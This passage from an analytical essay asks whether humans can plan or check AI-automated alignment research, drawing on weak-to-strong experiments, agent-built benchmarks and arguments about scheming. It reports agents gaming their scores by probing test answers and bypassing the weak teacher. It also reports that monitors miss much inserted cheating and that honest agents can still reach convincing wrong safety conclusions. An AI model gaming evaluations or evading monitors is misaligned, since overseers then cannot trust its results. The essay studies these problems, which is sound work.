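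Adding up shares stops making sense when harm requires several parts to act together. In the camera task, blocking the camera earns nothing unless the agent then pushes in a second box, which it can't do without first blocking the camera. Preventing either act removes all of the risk, so each is responsible for 100 percent of it and the shares add up to 200 percent.

Short lives can also raise the planner's part of the risk, which the formula holds constant. Workers who know little about the project are less able to scheme, but also less likely to notice someone else's scheme. Suppose 10 plans in 100 are harmful. Workers who know the project well might notice and object to five of them, so five get through. Workers who see only their own small task might catch one, so nine get through.

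Decisions may also move from the workers to the planner, which will have to make any decision that needs more context than a worker has. Suppose the workers start with 80 units of risk and the planner with 20. Short lives cut the workers' risk to 8, but if the additional decisions double the planner's risk to 40, the total is 48 rather than the 28 that the formula predicts.

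## Can people do the framing, or check it?

Premise 4 of the objection is that people can neither plan AI research well enough themselves nor check an AI's plans well enough, and the objection fails if either claim is false.

People have always planned research, but it is unclear whether they can frame problems quickly enough, and in enough detail, to direct thousands of AI workers.

### Nine agents and a fixed measure

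In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, people chose the problem and the measure of success, and AI did nearly everything else. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 a small version of a central problem in alignment, which is how people can supervise an AI smarter than themselves. In this version, a weak model takes the place of the people and labels examples, some of them wrongly. A stronger model learns from those labels, and a good training method makes it perform better than the weak one.

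The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers. Suppose the weak model is right 60 percent of the time, and the strong model would be right 80 percent of the time if trained on correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 65 percent recovers a quarter of the gap, so it scores 0.25.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers to pick the better of two chat replies. Their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 combined hours of work and cost about $18,000.

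The comparison is biased in the agents' favour. Two people working eight hours a day for a week work about 112 hours in total, and these two were tuning known methods instead of looking for new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and keep whatever happened to do well. But the agents had found something real, because their best method also scored 0.94 on maths problems and 0.47 on code, which they had not used to develop it. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on maths and made results worse on code.

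The researchers then tried one method on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, and the result improved by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. They tested only this method, with a simple way of reading the model's preferences, so a better attempt might still succeed.

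The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. One trick was to change the answer to a single test question and see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer. On the maths problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. The framing was at fault, since a more capable agent with the same instructions would have found more tricks.

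Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without exploiting them. Designing an evaluation is also framing, because it determines what will count as an answer. This evidence suggests that people can act as the planner for a problem that has a good score, and that most of the planner's job is building that score.

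### How much direction helps

Each of the nine agents had started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using tools to look inside a model or giving some training examples more weight than others. A second team of nine, given no suggestions, soon settled on a few approaches and made much slower progress, though it still reached almost three times the human score.

More detailed help made the agents' work worse. When agents had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, they rushed into full experiments when a small test would have shown that an idea rested on a false assumption. They also did much worse when they began with a long list of specific ideas written by Claude. Both observations come from logs of the system's development, and Wen and colleagues did not confirm them at full scale.

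In the August 2026 study with ideas from 28 researchers, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, because the two studies tested different things. The vague suggestions in the earlier study helped by spreading a team out, and any nine different suggestions might have done that, whoever chose them. In the later study, each guided run received one specific idea and had to implement it faithfully before trying anything else. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), who describe this study more fully in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, point out that the test doesn't show whether human ideas help, because guided and unguided runs read the same published research.

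The later agents also ran on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, which may need less help. Chen and colleagues also tried giving five agents five different human ideas, which is closer to the April test, and it made no difference to the scores. The April result compares just two teams, so some of the gap could be luck.

In both studies, people had already picked the problem and built the measures of success. Neither shows what happens when they don't.

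### When agents design the test

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) at Meta tried something closer to that in *Aligning Autoresearch*. They had an agent running Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 build benchmarks for other research agents. It wrote ten tasks with instructions and grading rules, saw how well two models solved them, read an AI judge's criticism and revised the tasks, repeating the process for ten rounds. A benchmark is useful only if it leaves room for improvement, so low scores are a good sign if the tasks are sound.

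The task in one benchmark was to judge whether a scientific paper's authors had really answered a reviewer's criticism. The table shows three models' scores on the best version the agent produced. Nemotron had no part in the revisions. In the first row, the agent chose its own subject.

| What people supplied | Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 84 | 80 |
| One sentence stating the aim | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 |
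| A detailed specification and chosen sources | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 |

Telling the agent what to measure barely helped, and telling it how to measure and from what material roughly halved the scores. On a second benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that have already failed, detailed help lowered every score by at least 28 points compared with no help.

People could also rescue a project halfway through. On a third benchmark, progress had stalled after five rounds, so Li and colleagues split the run into two copies. One copy received three instructions, including one to give the solvers complete files instead of excerpts. Muse Spark ended up scoring 64.2 on that copy's tasks and 88.1 on the other copy's.

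Some of the gain may come from the hand-picked sources and not from better framing. The first row is also a single run, and the same model wrote the tasks and judged whether they were sound. Claude Opus 5, a stronger outside model, scored 84.4 on the detailed version of the second benchmark, so that version was still fairly easy for it. Li and colleagues expect agents to need less direction as they improve, but for now this is the most direct evidence that people add something to the framing. To do it, they had to write a detailed specification, which takes time.

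### The speed limit

Suppose people do a share *h* of a project, measured by how long the work took before AI, and AI does the rest *s* times faster. By Amdahl's law, the whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

The project's speed-up stays below 1/*h* however large *s* becomes. If people keep 30 percent of the work, the limit is 3.33 times. AI that is ten times faster makes the project 2.7 times faster, and AI that is a hundred times faster makes it 3.26 times faster. For the thirtyfold speed-up that Barnett and Gillen had in mind, people could keep at most a thirtieth of the work, or 24 minutes out of every 12 hours.

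Hiring more planners lets a laboratory run more projects but does little to speed up a single project in which each decision depends on the last. The laboratory can also use AI to make its planners faster. If AI halves the time framing takes, the limit in the example doubles to 6.7. But the AI is then doing part of the framing, and people have to judge its suggestions.

The size of *h* at AI companies is hard to find out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes setting direction as a "single-digit fraction of work" that people do while Claude does the rest. Taken literally, that puts the limit between 11 and 100. But Anthropic doesn't explain where the figure comes from, and uses it only to argue what would follow if people spent most of their time on direction.

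The Decoder reported this figure as the share of decisions about direction that people make, which is close to the opposite of what Anthropic wrote. Anthropic gives no percentage for these decisions, but it writes that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose, and that people chose the problem and the scoring in the weak-to-strong project. So the figure is not evidence that Claude has taken over most of the decisions about direction.

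Researchers' estimates of how much more they produce with AI give a rough check on *h*, people's share of the old work. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that AI let them produce about four times as much. If that were right, *h* could be no more than a quarter. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller, which would allow a larger *h*.

The only counts of who makes which decisions come from customers' sessions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the decisions in each session. On average, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and 20 percent of those about how to do it. Most of these people were not doing AI research, and the count excludes sessions that ran with no one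 present, where Claude presumably makes more of the decisions.

eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that high-level planning is a small part of what agents do at OpenAI. This doesn't show who does the planning, because it is also a small part of what most human researchers do.

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude could take over some of these decisions. The company found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had chosen an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another instance of Claude, which had been shown how the session turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It judged Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51 percent of the time and that of the later Mythos Preview 64 percent.

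In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. If both figures hold in general, Mythos Preview would beat the researcher more than half the time only if over two-thirds of the researcher's moves were bad. It would be more useful as an adviser to someone who can recognise a better suggestion. That again makes the person a judge, and Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company.

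### Why a frame is harder to check than an answer

If people can't keep up as planners, they might let an AI plan and only review its choices. A reviewer of the flattery study could check its results by recomputing the rates, but could not tell from the plan that conversations were missing.

Asking an AI what is missing only partly solves this problem. If it replies that the study includes no objections to the chatbot's wrong answers, a person can see within a minute that this matters, but if it replies that nothing is missing, the person has nothing to check. Approval of single steps in MONA is limited in the same way, since an overseer can't approve a step that nobody has proposed.

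Scores don't reveal every gap either. One benchmark built by Li and colleagues' agent had hints to the answers in its files, so models scored almost perfectly and the tasks looked too easy rather than broken. In another case, the agent cited a textbook chapter but had saved only a university's home page. The AI judge found both faults by reading the files, so careful reviewers with a list of what to look for can catch a good deal.

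AI monitors still miss many faults, even when the evidence is in the log. Li and colleagues also collected 169 logs of research agents that had cheated. In most of them, the researchers had inserted the cheating. The typical log had 264 commands, one of which was a cheat. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored about 65 out of 100 at identifying the cheating commands. Monitors can't find a missing experiment this way, because it leaves no command in the log.

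Ecologists' method for estimating how many animals they failed to count can also estimate how many gaps reviewers missed in a plan. Suppose two reviewers work separately, and one finds 12 gaps and the other 10, with six in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's gaps, so probably found about half of all the gaps, which suggests a total of 20. Together they found 16, so about four are still missing. This works only if the reviewers miss things independently. Two instances of the same model may overlook the same gaps, and their agreement will then make the plan look more complete than it is.

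Finding the gaps may not be enough. In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the right objections, and the agents responded by adding caveats.

### Which research can people judge?

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate, "number-go-up" research, has a clear measure to improve, as in the weak-to-strong project. In "normal science", people have to interpret results, but they can keep correcting their views with experiments and mathematical proofs. In "conceptual research", neither experiments nor proofs can settle the question by the time someone needs the answer, so people can only think and argue about it. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy and forecasting the distant future, where experts keep disagreeing for a long time.

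The categories do not depend on how much thought the research takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because people could test its predictions.

Much of alignment research is normal science under this scheme, and Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about automating that part. But he counts some alignment research as conceptual, including work on what could go wrong with future AI, overall safety strategies and Garrabrant's paper on logical induction. He presumably includes that paper, even though it is full of theorems, because a proof can show that a method meets a definition but not that the definition was the right one to aim for.

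A single project can involve more than one kind of research. Raising the weak-to-strong score is number-go-up research, but whether two small models are a good stand-in for people supervising a superhuman AI is a conceptual question that nobody can test yet. Framing is often the kind of work people are worst at judging, even when the work that follows is easy to grade. There are exceptions, such as the colouring argument for the chessboard, which anyone can check. Physicists can eventually test a frame by its predictions, but in alignment the decisive test may be the release of a dangerous system.

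People also judge work by what they know about whoever did it. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a manager's checks would catch accidental bugs but not deliberately hidden ones, and the manager can still rely on an employee who has no wish to hide any. A laboratory could likewise accept an AI's plan that it can't fully check if it had good evidence that the AI was honestly trying to help.

### Wrong conclusions from honest agents

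In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute warn that automated safety research could produce an assessment that convinces everyone but is wrong, even if no AI is scheming (secretly pursuing a hidden goal). They imagine a laboratory whose agents research whether the next model is safe. Someone then has to combine all of this research into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next model is to scheme.

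Their argument rests on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people misjudge in consistent ways. One such task is deciding what a test on today's models shows about a more capable model. Another is the planner's job of steering a body of research, which includes judging whether it is broad enough.

Training on people's approval makes the mistakes in such tasks harder to find. Suppose an agent's reports contain 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 percent of the obvious errors and 10 percent of the subtle ones, for a total of 50. If training then removes exactly the errors they caught, five obvious and 45 subtle ones remain, and the same reviewers will find nine of them. The research appears to have improved more than fivefold, but the number of errors has only halved.

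Studies that are each correct can also lead to a wrong conclusion when combined. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all suggest a model isn't scheming but share an assumption. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the model is as likely as not to be scheming, each study would miss a scheming model half the time, and none gives a false alarm. If the studies are independent and all ten find nothing, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. But if there is a 10 percent chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case none of the studies could detect scheming, the chance of scheming is about 9 percent.

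Splitting up the assessment doesn't avoid these difficulties. Somebody still has to judge how relevant each experiment is, and somebody has to know which studies would fail together. Short-lived reviewers who each see one study would struggle to notice that all ten depend on the same assumption.

Bowkis and colleagues describe a possible problem, and they accept that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. Human research has shared assumptions and blind spots too. They expect AI research to be worse partly because there will be much more of it and because instances of one model make similar mistakes. They also think errors matter more in safety research than in most sciences, where later work usually corrects them, because a laboratory that trusts a wrong safety assessment may not get another try.

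### Starting with the research that people can grade

Carlsmith responds to such worries by proposing to automate the research that people can evaluate, and use it to get better at evaluating the rest. For instance, agents could run a great many experiments on ways to help people judge work beyond their expertise. In one such experiment, physicists who don't know string theory could try to reproduce the field's latest results with help from an AI that has never seen them. Specialists already know those results, so they can tell which forms of help work.

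The same approach could test how well people judge frames. Researchers could take the plan of a good published study, remove an essential control and see how often reviewers notice, with and without AI help. This would measure only how well people spot omissions that somebody already knows about, but nobody has measured even that yet.

Anthropic hopes for a more direct benefit. If agents find much better methods for weak models to train strong ones, people could use those methods to train AI on tasks that are hard to grade. One of Anthropic's examples of such a task is deciding the scope of a research project, which is a form of framing.

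Some evidence suggests that gradable work can help with a real product. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 percent for the released version. The best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples. But the audit covered ten failures that people had already identified, and Sonnet 5 was trying to raise that same audit score. Chen and colleagues note that an agent has nothing to work on when a failure is so new that nobody has built a test for it.

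The step from gradable to ungradable work is still untested. The weak-to-strong methods were tried in three settings where success was easy to measure, and they became less reliable as the setting changed. They scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, and showed no clear gain on a commercial model. Bowkis and colleagues add that nobody can directly check whether training on gradable tasks has carried over to tasks that people can't judge.

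Carlsmith suggests training an AI on problems that people can grade, then testing it on harder ones that they can also grade. The result gives some idea of how the AI will do on a third, still harder level. The risk is that the third level differs in kind from the first two. As long as reviewers are right, an AI that learned to find the truth will give the same answers as one that learned to find what reviewers approve of. When reviewers start to make mistakes, the two AIs' answers will differ, and the reviewers will prefer the answers of the AI that learned to get their approval.

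People may not need to go that far at first. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy AI researcher as good as the best human ones mainly through the kind of experiments they already know how to judge, with few conceptual advances. Assessing whether that AI is safe would still be partly conceptual, but people would have to get one such judgement right instead of thousands.

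The plan also depends on which research speeds up first. Carlsmith notes that research on making AI more capable has plenty of clear measures, so agents can help with it at least as easily. On Anthropic's standard test of speeding up the code that trains a small model, Claude achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025 and about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. There is no comparable test of the ability to judge a research plan.
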